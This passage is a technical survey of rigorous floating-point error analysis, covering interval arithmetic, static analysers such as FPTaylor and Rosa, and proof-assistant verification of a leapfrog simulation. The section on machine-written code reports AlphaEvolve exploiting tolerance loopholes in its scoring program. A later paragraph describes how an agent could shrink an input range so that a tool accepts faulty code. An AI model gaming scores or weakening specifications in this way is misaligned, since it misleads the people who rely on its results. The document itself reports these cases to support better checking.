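An input can also be a range. For x between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) takes values from 0 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and returns [0, 1]. The upper bound of 1 would require x to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of x as a separate number, a weakness known as the dependency problem.

The quadratic has the same weakness. For b from 3 to 100, the smaller root runs from −0.382 to −0.010. The textbook form gives [−48.9, 48.5], because it combines −b at one end of the range with √(b² − 4) at the other. The conjugate step that removed the cancellation also removes this dependency, so the rewritten form gives the true range, apart from rounding. It still contains b twice, but both terms of the sum increase with b, so they reach their extremes at the same b.

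In a loop, the excess width can multiply. An example is the map x ← 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. If the current interval is [m − r, m + r], inside [0, 1], the largest product for x(1 − x) is (m + r)(1 − m + r) and the smallest is (m − r)(1 − m − r). They differ by 2r, the width of the interval for x, so the factor 4 makes the new interval four times as wide. An initial width of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 0.5 after 26 steps. The map itself multiplies a small error by |4(1 − 2x)|, which averages 2 over a long run, so an ordinary calculation takes about 52 steps to lose its digits. Once the interval extends beyond [0, 1], it grows even faster and overflows about ten steps later.

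This can happen even when the problem is easy. INTLAB's demonstration solves 50 equations. In the i-th equation, the first i unknowns add up to a given number cᵢ. Subtracting neighbouring equations gives each unknown as cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁, and the condition number is only 64. The usual program subtracts all the earlier unknowns from cᵢ. In interval arithmetic their widths add up, so each new unknown's interval is roughly twice as wide as the previous one. The enclosures start with 14 certain digits and end with one or two. INTLAB's documentation warns that simply replacing every operation in an algorithm with its interval version "will most certainly fail in practice". A method that encloses the error of a computed solution gets about 15 digits for the same equations.

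### Narrower enclosures and their cost

The table compares the usual remedies on x(1 − x), which over [0, 1] has a true range of [0, 0.25].

| Method | Enclosure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 1] | Two rounded results for every number |
| Splitting into 100 pieces | [0, 0.255] | 100ᵈ pieces for d variables |
| Affine arithmetic | [0, 0.5] | A list of terms that grows with the program |
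| Taylor model of degree 2 | [0, 0.25] | Many coefficients if there are many variables |
| Ball arithmetic | [−0.5, 1] | Little more than one high-precision run |
| Higher precision | [0, 1] | Slower arithmetic |

Splitting works because interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences of x take different values, and those values can differ less on a narrow piece. With n equal pieces (n even), the upper end is 0.25 + 1/(2n), so halving the excess takes twice as many pieces. With several variables, the number of pieces soon becomes the limiting factor. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026) uses analysis to reduce a problem about arbitrary probability distributions to four parameters before covering the four-dimensional region with interval checks.

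Affine arithmetic writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x is ½ + ½ε and 1 − x is ½ − ½ε. Because both use the same ε, the linear terms of the product cancel, leaving ¼ − ¼ε². The standard rule replaces the ε² term with a new unknown of size ¼, which gives [0, 0.5]. On a narrow interval this term is tiny, since its size is the square of the radius. The bounds in the chaotic loop therefore widen at about the map's own rate for most of the run. But every rounded operation can add another unknown, and later operations have to include all of them in their calculations.

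Taylor models represent a computed value as a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval that bounds whatever the polynomial leaves out. With t = x − ½, x(1 − x) becomes the polynomial ¼ − t², which leaves nothing out, so the computed range is exact. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables, and a polynomial of degree 4 in six variables has 210.

A remainder interval can also enclose discretisation error. For f(x) = eˣ at 0 and h = 0.1, the quotient (f(h) − f(0))/h is 1.0517. By Taylor's theorem, the quotient exceeds the derivative by h/2 times a value of f″ somewhere between 0 and 0.1. That value lies in [1, 1.1052], so the derivative lies in [0.9964, 1.0018]. Interval arithmetic applied to the quotient alone would give a narrow interval around 1.0517 that does not contain the true derivative, 1.

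Ball arithmetic stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius instead of two endpoints. *Linear dependence of time-frequency shifts of a Schwartz function* (Faulhuber, Petersen et al., 2026) describes how the library Arb does this. The midpoint has as many bits as the user asks for, while the radius has a fixed low precision and always rounds up, which avoids the need for a second long number. Balls still have the dependency problem, and on wide intervals they can do worse than endpoints, as the table shows. They therefore suit high-precision calculations with narrow inputs.

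Higher precision narrows an enclosure only if rounding caused its width. Rounding was the cause in the textbook form at b = 10⁸, and with 120 significant bits the enclosure is narrower than a ten-thousandth of a unit in the last place of a double. By contrast, [0, 1] × [0, 1] is [0, 1] at any precision. Higher precision also does not replace outward rounding. The checking programs of *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) may use ordinary double precision to suggest where to split a region, but they can accept an inequality only on the basis of an interval calculation.

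The running time depends heavily on the implementation. INTLAB multiplies two ordinary 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in 0.016 seconds. When both matrices contain wide intervals, the tightest method takes 11.7 seconds, while a faster method that may overestimate the radius by up to 50% takes 0.12 seconds. In the demonstration, the faster method overestimated widths by at most 6%. Wider output is still sound if it contains the best possible interval, as *A noisy min-max game on trees* (2026) notes of its own Python package.

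### Branches and invalid inputs

A comparison between intervals may have no definite answer. For example, [1, 3] < [4, 5] is true whichever numbers the intervals stand for, but [1, 4] < [3, 5] can be true or false. Flatt's thesis *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* (2022) treats the undecided case as a third truth value. When the condition of an if-statement is undecided, the program evaluates both branches and returns an interval that covers both results. This is sound, but a loop that runs until two successive values agree to 10⁻⁶ may never end, because intervals wider than that can't show that the values agree so closely.

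A similar problem arises when an interval contains both valid and invalid inputs to a square root or division. For b from 1.9 to 2.1, b² − 4 lies in [−0.39, 0.41], so the quadratic has a real root for some values of b and none for others. When the input to a real square root goes out of range, INTLAB lets the user choose between a NaN, a complex result with a warning and a complex result without one. A NaN for the whole interval would discard the valid inputs too.

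*An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* (Flatt and Panchekha, 2021), on which the thesis builds, instead attaches two yes-or-no flags to every interval. One records whether an error is possible and the other whether it is certain. An error is certain for b = 1 but only possible for b from 1.9 to 2.1. Sometimes an error appears possible only because of rounding. In two-digit decimal arithmetic, the denominator (−1.1)⁷ + 2 has the enclosure [0.0, 0.1], which allows a division by zero. Single precision narrows the enclosure to values near 0.05128 and rules out division by zero.

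Panchekha is one of Herbie's creators, and the work addresses a problem for any such tool, which needs the exact answer at a sampled input to measure a program's error there. The standard method evaluates the formula in interval arithmetic at increasing precision until both ends of the interval round to the same double, which is the correctly rounded answer. But the method can run forever. If x and y are both 10¹⁰, then xʸ is too large even for common high-precision libraries, and xʸ/(xʸ + 2) evaluates to [0, ∞] however many digits the program uses. Flatt and Panchekha therefore mark each end that overflow has fixed. When the marks show that more digits would not narrow the interval, the program stops and reports that it cannot determine the answer.

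Their third extension searches for valid inputs. For example, the inverse sine of x + 2007 is defined only for x from −2008 to −2006. That range contains about 0.0001% of all doubles, so random sampling almost never finds a valid input. The search splits the input space into boxes, discards those where an error is certain, and splits the undecided ones again.

They built all three extensions into a library called Rival and tested it on 481 expressions. Rival determined the answer for 18,824 inputs, compared with 11,744 for the corresponding function in Mathematica, a commercial algebra system. It returned a completely indeterminate result 746 times, and Mathematica did so 7,617 times, including 64 cases that ended in a fatal error.

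### Rounding difference or bug

When an optimised kernel disagrees with its reference by more than the tolerance, a developer has to decide whether to loosen the tolerance or look for a bug. The wrong choice can leave a bug in place for years. In 2021 a developer noticed that the training loss in Hugging Face's Transformers library changed with the batch size. The cause was a bug, but it was mistaken for rounding error and stayed in the library until 2024.

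Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When AllClose Fails*, built a tool called RENDER to decide whether a kernel disagrees with a reference result because of rounding or a bug. It reruns the kernel on the input that caused the disagreement and tracks an interval for every array element. After each operation, it widens the interval by the error given in the hardware's documentation, such as two units in the last place for fast division. For a matrix product, it adds a version of the dot-product bound that holds for any order of summation, so it does not need the library's source code. If the reference result lies inside the final interval, RENDER attributes the difference to rounding. Otherwise, it reports a bug.

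The main test used 20 problems that developers had reported for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Sixteen were rounding differences and four were bugs.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| RENDER | 20 |
| Rerunning the kernel in higher precision | 15 |
| SATIRE, which bounds rounding error symbolically | 12 |

In one report, a matrix product differed from the reference by up to 0.1875. The developer suspected a bug, but the difference came from the order in which parallel threads added their partial sums. In another, the reference value of 0.23 fell outside RENDER's interval of [0.32, 0.37], which correctly indicated a compiler bug. On average, a kernel took 2.7 times as long to run with intervals.

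The perfect score probably overstates the tool's accuracy somewhat. Seven of the reports were still open, and Zhan and colleagues labelled those partly by analysing them with RENDER before consulting the developers. Four bugs are also too few to show how often the tool would miss one. A bug with a small effect can stay inside the interval. This happened in one of seven further cases from whole neural networks, where a handwritten formula for the hyperbolic tangent introduced a small error that RENDER wrongly classified as rounding error. When the researchers widened the intervals by assuming the lowest precision throughout, the tool missed the compiler bug too.

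RENDER's intervals are not strictly sound either. Zhan and colleagues store the endpoints in double precision and acknowledge that NVIDIA does not guarantee the documented error limits. RENDER also follows only the branch that the program took. If a is 1.00 ± 0.05 and b is 0.99 ± 0.10, it encloses the larger of the two in [0.95, 1.05], although b could be as large as 1.09. These shortcuts are reasonable in a debugging tool, but a tool that guarantees correctness could not use them.

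### Intervals and machine-written code

The Triton study does not specify whether a model wrote any of the kernels, and little published work applies interval arithmetic to ordinary model-written numerical code. The closest example is *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), which audited 174 short Python programs that language models had written to control the rolling of hot steel. One layer of the audit used intervals to bound the values a program could produce, though not its rounding error. The audit, which also used an SMT solver, proved key safety properties for all 174 programs, usually in a fraction of a second each. The best controller still stalled under operating conditions outside those used in the search, because none of the properties required it to make progress.

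More evidence comes from mathematics, where models write programs that search for record-breaking constructions. The scoring program is the numerical code that most needs a guarantee in this work. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite search programs over many generations and keeps those that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring.

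Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's search for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The scoring program accepted distances as equal if they agreed to within a small tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹², for instance, points within 10⁻¹³ of one another all count as equally far from any other vertex. Tao, one of the study's four authors, recommends scoring with exact or interval arithmetic, and using worst-case bounds wherever a measurement is uncertain.

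Interval arithmetic alone would not have settled the polygon problem. It can prove that two points are at least 0.01 apart, which would have stopped the trick. But it usually cannot prove that two distances are equal, because an interval of any width that contains zero also contains other numbers. Proving equality needs exact arithmetic. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, scores arrangements of equal spheres around a central one, where neighbouring spheres may touch but not overlap. Touching is an exact equality, so the scoring program uses whole-number coordinates and compares squared distances as integers.

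A search can exploit gaps between the moments a program checks, as well as rounding errors. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that fits around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program that checks the shape's position at 1,000 moments would accept a shape that passes through the wall between two of those moments. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. With this stricter scoring, AlphaEvolve still found the best known sofa.

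Faulhuber and colleagues had to close the same kind of gap. In a dialogue with them, GPT-5.6 Pro developed a counterexample to the HRT conjecture, which says that finitely many copies of a function, shifted in time and frequency, are never linearly dependent. The version with twelve copies requires a certain error to stay below 1/3 for every x from 0 to 1. A 256-bit computation in Arb proved that a bound on this error is below 0.328813 at 2,048 evenly spaced points. A calculation with exact fractions then showed that the error changes at a rate of at most 17.2801. Every x is within 1/4,096 of one of the points, so the error can grow by less than 0.004219 between points. The error therefore stays below 0.333032, which leaves a margin of 0.0003. Rounding at 256 bits is negligible next to that margin, and most of the difference between 0.328813 and 1/3 is used to cover the x values between the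 points.

Making every score rigorous can be slow, so some projects search in ordinary arithmetic and certify only the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) looks for a smaller exponent ω, where multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on a GPU. A separate program then converted the best solution to fractions, replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded so that it could not overstate the result, and calculated everything else exactly. If the search had exploited rounding errors, its solution would have failed this check, but only after the search had used up its computing time.

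This arrangement also removes the need to trust the search code. Claude helped write the software for *NeuralCert* (2026) and debug its problems, including numerical failures, but the bounds rest on an exact-arithmetic certificate that others can check independently.

The checking program itself can still be wrong. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its certificate follows the first 140 updates using intervals with fractions as endpoints, rounds the endpoints outward to keep the fractions short, and confirms before each division that the denominator cannot be zero. The certificate is implemented in two computer algebra systems, SymPy and SageMath, to protect against a bug in either one. But both implementations follow the same mathematical specification, so a mistake there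 would affect both. The paper therefore lists each of the sixteen certified statements next to the lemma that uses it, so readers can compare them.

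## Bounding rounding error for every input by static analysis

Interval arithmetic can enclose the smaller root for a single b or for a whole range of b. Over a range, though, the width of the result includes the spread of the exact roots as well as the rounding error, so it doesn't show how accurate the code is. Static analysis tools bound the rounding error alone, for every input in the range, by analyzing the program's operations without running it.

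### From error terms to a bound

Solovyev, Baranowski and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-Off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions*, describe how this works in FPTaylor, a tool from the University of Utah. FPTaylor replaces every operation with the standard model plus a tiny extra term,

computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + d) + η, with |d| ≤ u.

The η covers results below the format's normal range, where a bound on relative error fails. In double precision it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵.

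The program is now a function F of its input x and of the error terms d₁ to dₖ, one for each operation that can round. If all the error terms are zero, F equals the exact formula f(x). For some other, unknown values of the error terms, F equals what the machine returns. The tool has to find how far F can be from f when each error term can be anything from −u to u.

Searching over all the error terms directly is too hard, because a program with fifty operations adds fifty unknowns. FPTaylor therefore expands F to first order:

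F(x, d₁, …, dₖ) = f(x) + s₁(x)d₁ + … + sₖ(x)dₖ + R.

The sensitivity sᵢ(x) is the derivative of F with respect to dᵢ when all the error terms are zero. The remainder R collects the products of two error terms, which are of size u², and the η terms. In the worst case every dᵢ is u or −u, with whichever sign makes its contribution positive, so

|computed − exact| ≤ u · max(|s₁(x)| + … + |sₖ(x)|) + M,

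where the maximum is over all x in the range and M is an upper bound on |R|. Only the program's own inputs are left to search over.

That search has to be rigorous, so sampling isn't enough. FPTaylor uses branch and bound, which splits the input range into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the sum of sensitivities on each one. It discards a box if its upper bound is below a value that the sum already reaches elsewhere, and splits the others again. The largest upper bound left at the end is guaranteed to be at least the true maximum.

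Keeping the sensitivities as formulas in x gives a much tighter bound for t/(t + 1), with t between 0 and 999 in single precision. In a simple interval analysis, the addition can be off by 512u, and the division multiplies this error by t/(t + 1)². The analysis bounds that factor by using t = 999 in the numerator and t = 0 in the denominator, which gives an error bound of about 512,000u, or 0.03. In FPTaylor's expansion, the two sensitivities are −t/(t + 1) and t/(t + 1). Neither exceeds 1 in size, so the bound is 2u, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A programmer who needed an error below 0.001 and had only the interval bound would have switched to double precision unnecessarily.

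### The two quadratic formulas by hand

In the textbook form, (−b + √(b² − 4))/2, the square, the subtraction of 4, the square root and the subtraction of b can each round, while halving is exact. Write s for √(b² − 4). If only the square has a relative error d₁, the square root becomes √(b²(1 + d₁) − 4), whose derivative at d₁ = 0 is b²/(2s). After halving, the sensitivity is b²/(4s), or about b/4 for large b. The root is about 1/b in size, so the relative sensitivity is about b²/4. The same calculation for the other operations gives the following relative sensitivities for large b.

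| Operation | Textbook form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring b | b²/4 | 1/4 |
| Subtracting 4 | b²/4 | 1/4 |
| Square root | b²/2 | 1/2 |
| Subtracting or adding b | 1 | 1 |
| Final division | 0 | 1 |
| Total | about b² | 3 |

Multiplying the totals by u gives the familiar bounds of about 3u for the rewritten form and b²u for the textbook form. The textbook bound grows from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ at b = 10⁴ to more than 1 at b = 10⁸. The table also shows that nearly all of the b² comes from the three operations before the subtraction that cancels the digits. The subtraction itself contributes only 1.

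Even the rewritten form has a larger bound close to the double root, about 50u at b = 2.0001, because the problem itself is sensitive there.

The remainder is harmless in both forms. Relative to the root, it is about b²u² for the textbook form, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ at b = 10⁸, and a small multiple of u² for the rewritten form. But a tool may fail to prove this. FPTaylor computes one number M for the whole range, by default with interval arithmetic. For b from 10 to 10⁸, interval arithmetic would combine the largest b in a numerator with the smallest b in a denominator, making M far larger than 3u. The user can avoid this by splitting the range into 24 pieces on which b at most doubles. FPTaylor warns if M is large, since that can also mean that some denominator comes close to zero.

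Most of these tools report absolute errors unless the user asks for relative ones. FPTaylor computes a relative bound by dividing each sensitivity by f(x), which is possible only if f is never zero in the range.

### How the tools differ

FPTaylor treats the program as one formula, whereas Rosa and its successor Daisy analyze it one operation at a time and track a range and an error bound for every intermediate value. *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2017) explains that they compute the range and the error bound separately because the range determines how large the next rounding error can be.

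For the textbook form with b between 10 and 20, b² is at most 400, so its rounding error is at most 400u. Subtracting 4 adds at most 396u, for a total of 796u. The square root divides this error by at least 19.6 and adds at most 19.9u, which gives about 60.5u. Plain intervals put the result of subtracting b between −10.2 and 9.9, so this step adds at most 10.2u. Halving then gives a bound of 35u. An SMT solver can show that the difference is between −0.21 and −0.10, which reduces the final bound to 30u. FPTaylor's formula gives 20u, because it never combines the error of b² at b = 20 with the square root at b = 10.

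Rosa is meant to be a compiler. In Darulova and Kuncak, in *Sound Compilation of Reals* (2014), the programmer writes the formula over real numbers in a subset of the language Scala and states the input ranges and the largest permitted error. Rosa then picks the least precise number format for which it can prove that the code meets the requirement. In one example, the program computes the area of a triangle with sides 4, 8.5 and anything from about 4.5 to 6.5, and the permitted error is 10⁻¹¹. In double precision, Rosa's bound for the textbook formula is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so it rejects the formula. For a version that orders the sides by length the bound is 8.6 × 10⁻¹², and Rosa accepts it. (The textbook formula's true error may be below 10⁻¹¹ too, but Rosa can't prove it.)

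Gappa is the fastest of these tools but needs the most manual guidance. It combines interval arithmetic with rewriting rules, and users often have to give it hints, such as which input range to split and into how many pieces.

PRECiSA, from NASA, builds an error formula for each path through the program and then maximises it by branch and bound. *Rigorous Floating-Point Round-Off Error Analysis in PRECiSA 4.0* (Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that also models infinities, NaN and signed zeros. Its theorems assume that every intermediate value is finite, which the user's input ranges must guarantee. If b could be 10²⁰⁰, the proof for the quadratic would fail because b² would overflow.

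These tools are themselves complicated programs, so a bound is more trustworthy if a proof assistant can confirm it by checking every step of a formal proof.

| Tool | How it bounds the error | Input language | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gappa | Intervals, rewriting rules and hints | Its own | Rocq |
| Rosa | Range and error for each operation, with an SMT solver | Scala | None |
| Daisy | As Rosa, and it can also rewrite formulas | Scala | Rocq or HOL4, through the checker FloVer |
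| FPTaylor | First-order expansion and global search | Its own | HOL Light |
| PRECiSA | Error formula for each path and global search | PVS | PVS |

Fountoulakis and colleagues report that FPTaylor 0.9.3 produces HOL Light certificates, but Titolo and colleagues report that the feature appears to be deprecated in the latest release. Losing it would be a pity, because it has already exposed a serious bug in FPTaylor. When FPTaylor passed formulas as text to an algebra program, it left out the brackets around fractions, so for c = 111/100 it wrote 1/c as 1/111/100 instead of 1/(111/100). Its developers noticed only when HOL Light failed to verify one of the bounds. Checking is slow, however. FPTaylor usually finds a bound in a few seconds, but HOL Light took 28 minutes to verify the bound for a jet engine formula.

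Solovyev and colleagues also compared the tools on 24 formulas in double precision. Four of the results show how much the bounds can differ.

| Formula | Gappa, no hints | Rosa | PRECiSA | FPTaylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t/(t + 1) | 1,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Jet engine | 8,300,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Crashed | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Carbon gas | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
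| Rigid body | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All four tools are sound here, but a sound bound can be very loose, as when Gappa bounds the error of a number below 1 by 1,000. FPTaylor had the best bound, or shared it, on 23 of the 24 formulas. FPTaylor's own developers ran the comparison, and the ranking may be out of date because the other tools have since changed. FPTaylor's bounds were also at most 1.9 times the largest errors that a separate search program could find, which is better evidence of their quality than the ranking. FPTaylor got these results with a refined rounding model that HOL Light could not yet check. With the standard model, which HOL Light could check, most bounds were up to 1.6 times larger, but the one for t/(t + 1) was about 250 times larger.

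### Loops, branches, library functions and size

The formulas in that comparison have between 2 and 72 operations and no loops or branches, unlike most scientific code.

A loop with a fixed number of passes is easy to analyze in principle, because the tool can write it out as one long formula. PRECiSA can also handle a function applied to every element of a list without writing out each copy. A loop that runs until its values settle has no such formula. One example is the iteration x = −1/(b + x), which finds the smaller root of x² + bx + 1 = 0. Near the root, each pass multiplies the existing error by about x² and adds at most 2u of relative rounding error, so the accumulated rounding error stays below about 2u/(1 − x²) however long the loop runs. This bound is 2.02u at b = 10 and about 100u at b = 2.0001. The tools mostly can't find this argument, though a person can find it quickly. PRECiSA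 can extrapolate the error of a loop, but its developers have applied this technique only to simple programs whose error settles within a few passes. Proofs about whole algorithms with loops usually require a proof assistant.

Branches are hard to analyze because rounding can make the program take the wrong one. In eight-digit arithmetic, the discriminant of Forsythe's equation x² − 4x + 3.9999999 = 0 comes out as zero, so a program that branches on its sign would report one root instead of two.

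Rosa handles branches by considering four cases. In two of them, the exact and rounded calculations take the same branch, and the ordinary analysis applies. In the other two, they take different branches. The error is then at most the difference between the two branches' exact formulas plus the rounding error of the branch that ran. Rosa needs to bound this only for inputs close enough to the boundary that rounding could change which branch runs. If the branches nearly agree at the boundary, as they do in Rosa's triangle example, taking the wrong one adds little error.

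Some functions jump at the boundary between branches. Titolo and colleagues give the example of an air-traffic function that computes the time until two aircraft are at the same altitude. If s is their difference in altitude and v their relative vertical speed, the function returns −s/v when s·v is negative and −1 otherwise. Suppose s is 1,000 feet and v is really −10⁻¹⁰ feet per second, but an earlier rounding has made it zero. The function returns −1 instead of 10¹³ seconds. No error bound is useful for such a function, so PRECiSA also identifies the inputs for which the program might take the wrong branch. NASA has found real problems of this kind in its libraries for keeping aircraft apart and out of restricted areas.

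For library functions such as sine and logarithm, the analysis relies on an assumption about error that the tool can't check. IEEE 754 recommends correct rounding for these functions but does not require it. Solovyev and colleagues assumed a relative error of at most 1.5u in their experiments. They had never observed an error above 0.6 ulp in a few simple tests, but Java's documentation permits 1 ulp, which can be as much as 2u. A Java library with an error that large would invalidate the bound. Assuming 2u from the start is safer and has little downside.

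Large programs are hard to analyse because the error formula grows with the program. *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* (2020) reports that FPTaylor cannot handle large expressions, and introduces SATIRE, which can analyse expressions with thousands of operations by replacing parts of the error formula with constants calculated in advance. Titolo and colleagues point out that this version of SATIRE leaves out the remainder, so its bounds may be too small, and cite a later variant that includes it.

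PRECiSA saves work in a similar way, by replacing each function call with that function's worst-case error. In NASA's aircraft-avoidance library DAIDALUS, the full expansion of one function had not finished after five minutes, while the shortcut gave a bound of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The shortcut can loosen a bound because it discards how the arguments of different calls are related, but for the other functions in that module the bounds were as tight as without it, or slightly tighter.

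*Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) starts from FPTaylor's expansion but bounds the error with a stated probability, so the bound does not cover every input.

### Ranges and NaN in ordinary code

There is also a more mundane obstacle. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (2025) notes that to use most static tools on C programs, someone would first have to translate them into each tool's input language. The bound then applies to the translation, and a slip there can make it worthless for the program that runs. (Compilers can cause the same problem by reordering operations.)

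*Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) extends Stainless, a verifier for Scala programs, to floating-point arithmetic. The new version proves less than the rounding-error tools do, but it handles more realistic code, including classes, recursion and other features that those tools mostly don't support. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and SMT solvers look for a counterexample using the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. Stainless can then prove, for instance, that a result lies in a given range or is never NaN.

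This guarantees little about accuracy. At b = 10⁸, the textbook formula's result of −7.45 × 10⁻⁹ is off by 25%, but it would satisfy a requirement that the smaller root lie between −1 and 0. Checking such requirements would still catch many ordinary mistakes. The chess site Lichess, for example, computes a player's accuracy as 100 × (moves − errors)/moves, which should be between 0 and 100. Stainless found that with 1,073,741,832 moves and 730,144,766 errors the result is about −0.00003, because the multiplication by 100 overflows the integer format. No game will ever be that long, but dividing before multiplying fixes the problem with no downside. In Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets, Stainless found an input for which a calculation multiplies infinity by zero and returns NaN.

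To see how well this works on typical code, the researchers sampled 500 functions from Scala projects on GitHub. They dropped functions that, for example, did no floating-point computation, called external libraries or used unsupported language features, which left 103. Two of them independently wrote specifications for these functions. If Stainless found a mistake, they corrected the code and tried again. The final collection had 79 test programs.

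| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct, or refuted with a genuine counterexample | 65 (82%) |
| False counterexample | 8 |
| At least one condition left undecided | 6 |

All eight false counterexamples came from the 19 programs that use functions such as the exponential. Stainless uses only a few facts about these functions, such as that a sine lies between −1 and 1, so a solver can return values that fit those facts but are wrong. The researchers proved most of these facts from the code of the library functions.

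Nine of the 103 functions compare floating-point numbers, and none of them handles NaN properly. Two convert floating-point numbers to integers, and both do so unsafely. These counts are small, but they are not encouraging for code that people wrote and published. The 82% applies only to self-contained functions, since the study excluded 97 of the original 500 for calling external libraries. Scientific code relies heavily on such libraries.

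### Putting a language model in charge of the tools

A coding agent could do much of the work that keeps people from using these tools, such as translating the code, splitting the input range and trying different hints. Researchers have mostly studied other uses of models. Taldir and colleagues had models look for numerical errors themselves, and Nguyen and colleagues had them rewrite formulas. Fountoulakis and colleagues observe that systems in which models help write formal proofs do not specifically target error bounds.

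Splitting ranges is one part of this work that is safe to delegate to an agent. If the agent splits a range badly, the tool takes longer or returns a looser bound, but the bound is still true. Solovyev and colleagues found that splitting into even 100 pieces can make Gappa very slow and that it is often unclear which variable to split, so an agent could help a good deal by trial and error.

The tool takes the input range, the permitted error and the real-valued formula as given, and does not check whether they are right. An agent that cannot get the textbook quadratic formula accepted for b up to 10⁸ can lower the limit to 100, and the tool will then correctly prove a relative error of about 10⁻¹². Someone has to compare the stated range with the one the application needs. This takes judgement even when nobody is trying to weaken the specification. For nine source files in the Stainless study,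 the two annotators could not agree on what the code was supposed to do, so the researchers kept both versions of the specification.

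## Proving error bounds for whole algorithms in a proof assistant

Static analysis tools struggle with loops that run until their values settle, and they bound rounding error but not discretisation error. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle/HOL have neither restriction, because users can write a theorem about anything they can state mathematically. One theorem can cover a loop of any length, a whole equation solver, or the combined discretisation and rounding error, but somebody has to find the proof.

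Proofs about loops use induction. For the iteration x = −1/(b + x), for example, the bound on the relative rounding error is E = 2u/(1 − r²), where r is the exact root. The error is zero at the start, and if it is at most E before a pass, then, ignoring terms of size u², it is at most r²E + 2u = E afterwards. A person or a language model has to come up with E, and the proof assistant then checks the argument. A complete formal proof would also have to bound the u² terms and show that nothing overflows.

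### A verified simulation, step by step

Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved in Rocq that a short C program accurately simulates a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If q is the position and p the momentum, the equations are

dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q.

The program starts from q = 1 and p = 0 and takes 1,000 steps of length h = 1/32 in single precision, which covers about five full swings. Each step uses the leapfrog method:

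new q = q + hp − (h²/2)q,

new p = p − (h/2)(q + new q).

The proof begins with the discretisation error of one step in exact arithmetic. By Taylor's theorem, the true position after a step is

q + hp − (h²/2)q − (h³/6)p*,

where p* is the momentum at some moment during the step. Leapfrog reproduces everything except the last term, and its error in the momentum is also of size h³. Since p² + q² stays equal to 1 in the true solution, neither p nor q can exceed 1. Kellison and Appel prove that one step is off by at most h³, or about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵.

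Later steps can magnify an error that is already there. Leapfrog multiplies the pair (p, q) by the same 2 × 2 matrix at every step, and this matrix lengthens any vector by a factor of at most σ = 1.0000038. After n steps, the discretisation error is therefore at most

h³(1 + σ + σ² + … + σⁿ⁻¹).

For 1,000 steps the sum in brackets is about 1,002, which gives a bound of 0.0306.

Kellison and Appel bounded the rounding error of a single step with VCFloat2, a Rocq library that bounds the rounding error of an expression mostly automatically. It needs fixed ranges for p and q, and its bound holds only while they stay in those ranges. Because rounding errors could push them out, Kellison and Appel chose ranges slightly wider than exact arithmetic requires and used induction. In exact arithmetic, leapfrog can lengthen the pair (p, q) to at most 1.00383 over the whole run, so they allowed values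 from −1.0041 to 1.0041. For these ranges, VCFloat2 bounds the rounding error by 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The induction proves together, for every step up to the thousandth, that p and q are still in range and that the accumulated rounding error is small enough to keep them there for the next step. The same matrix magnifies rounding errors, so the bound on the total is again about 1,002 times the bound for one step, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

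The triangle inequality combines the two bounds. The distance from the true solution to the computed solution is at most the distance from the true solution to exact leapfrog plus the distance from exact leapfrog to the computed solution. The final theorem bounds the total by 0.0308.

The discretisation bound is more than 200 times the rounding bound, so switching to double precision would hardly improve the guarantee. Halving the step size would cut the discretisation bound to about a quarter, because the bound for each step would fall by a factor of eight while the number of steps doubled. A tool that bounds only rounding error would have given a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which leaves out nearly all of the possible error.

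The bound is also rather loose. The true position is the cosine of the time, and leapfrog runs ahead of it by h²/24 of the elapsed time, so the actual discretisation error is about 0.0013.

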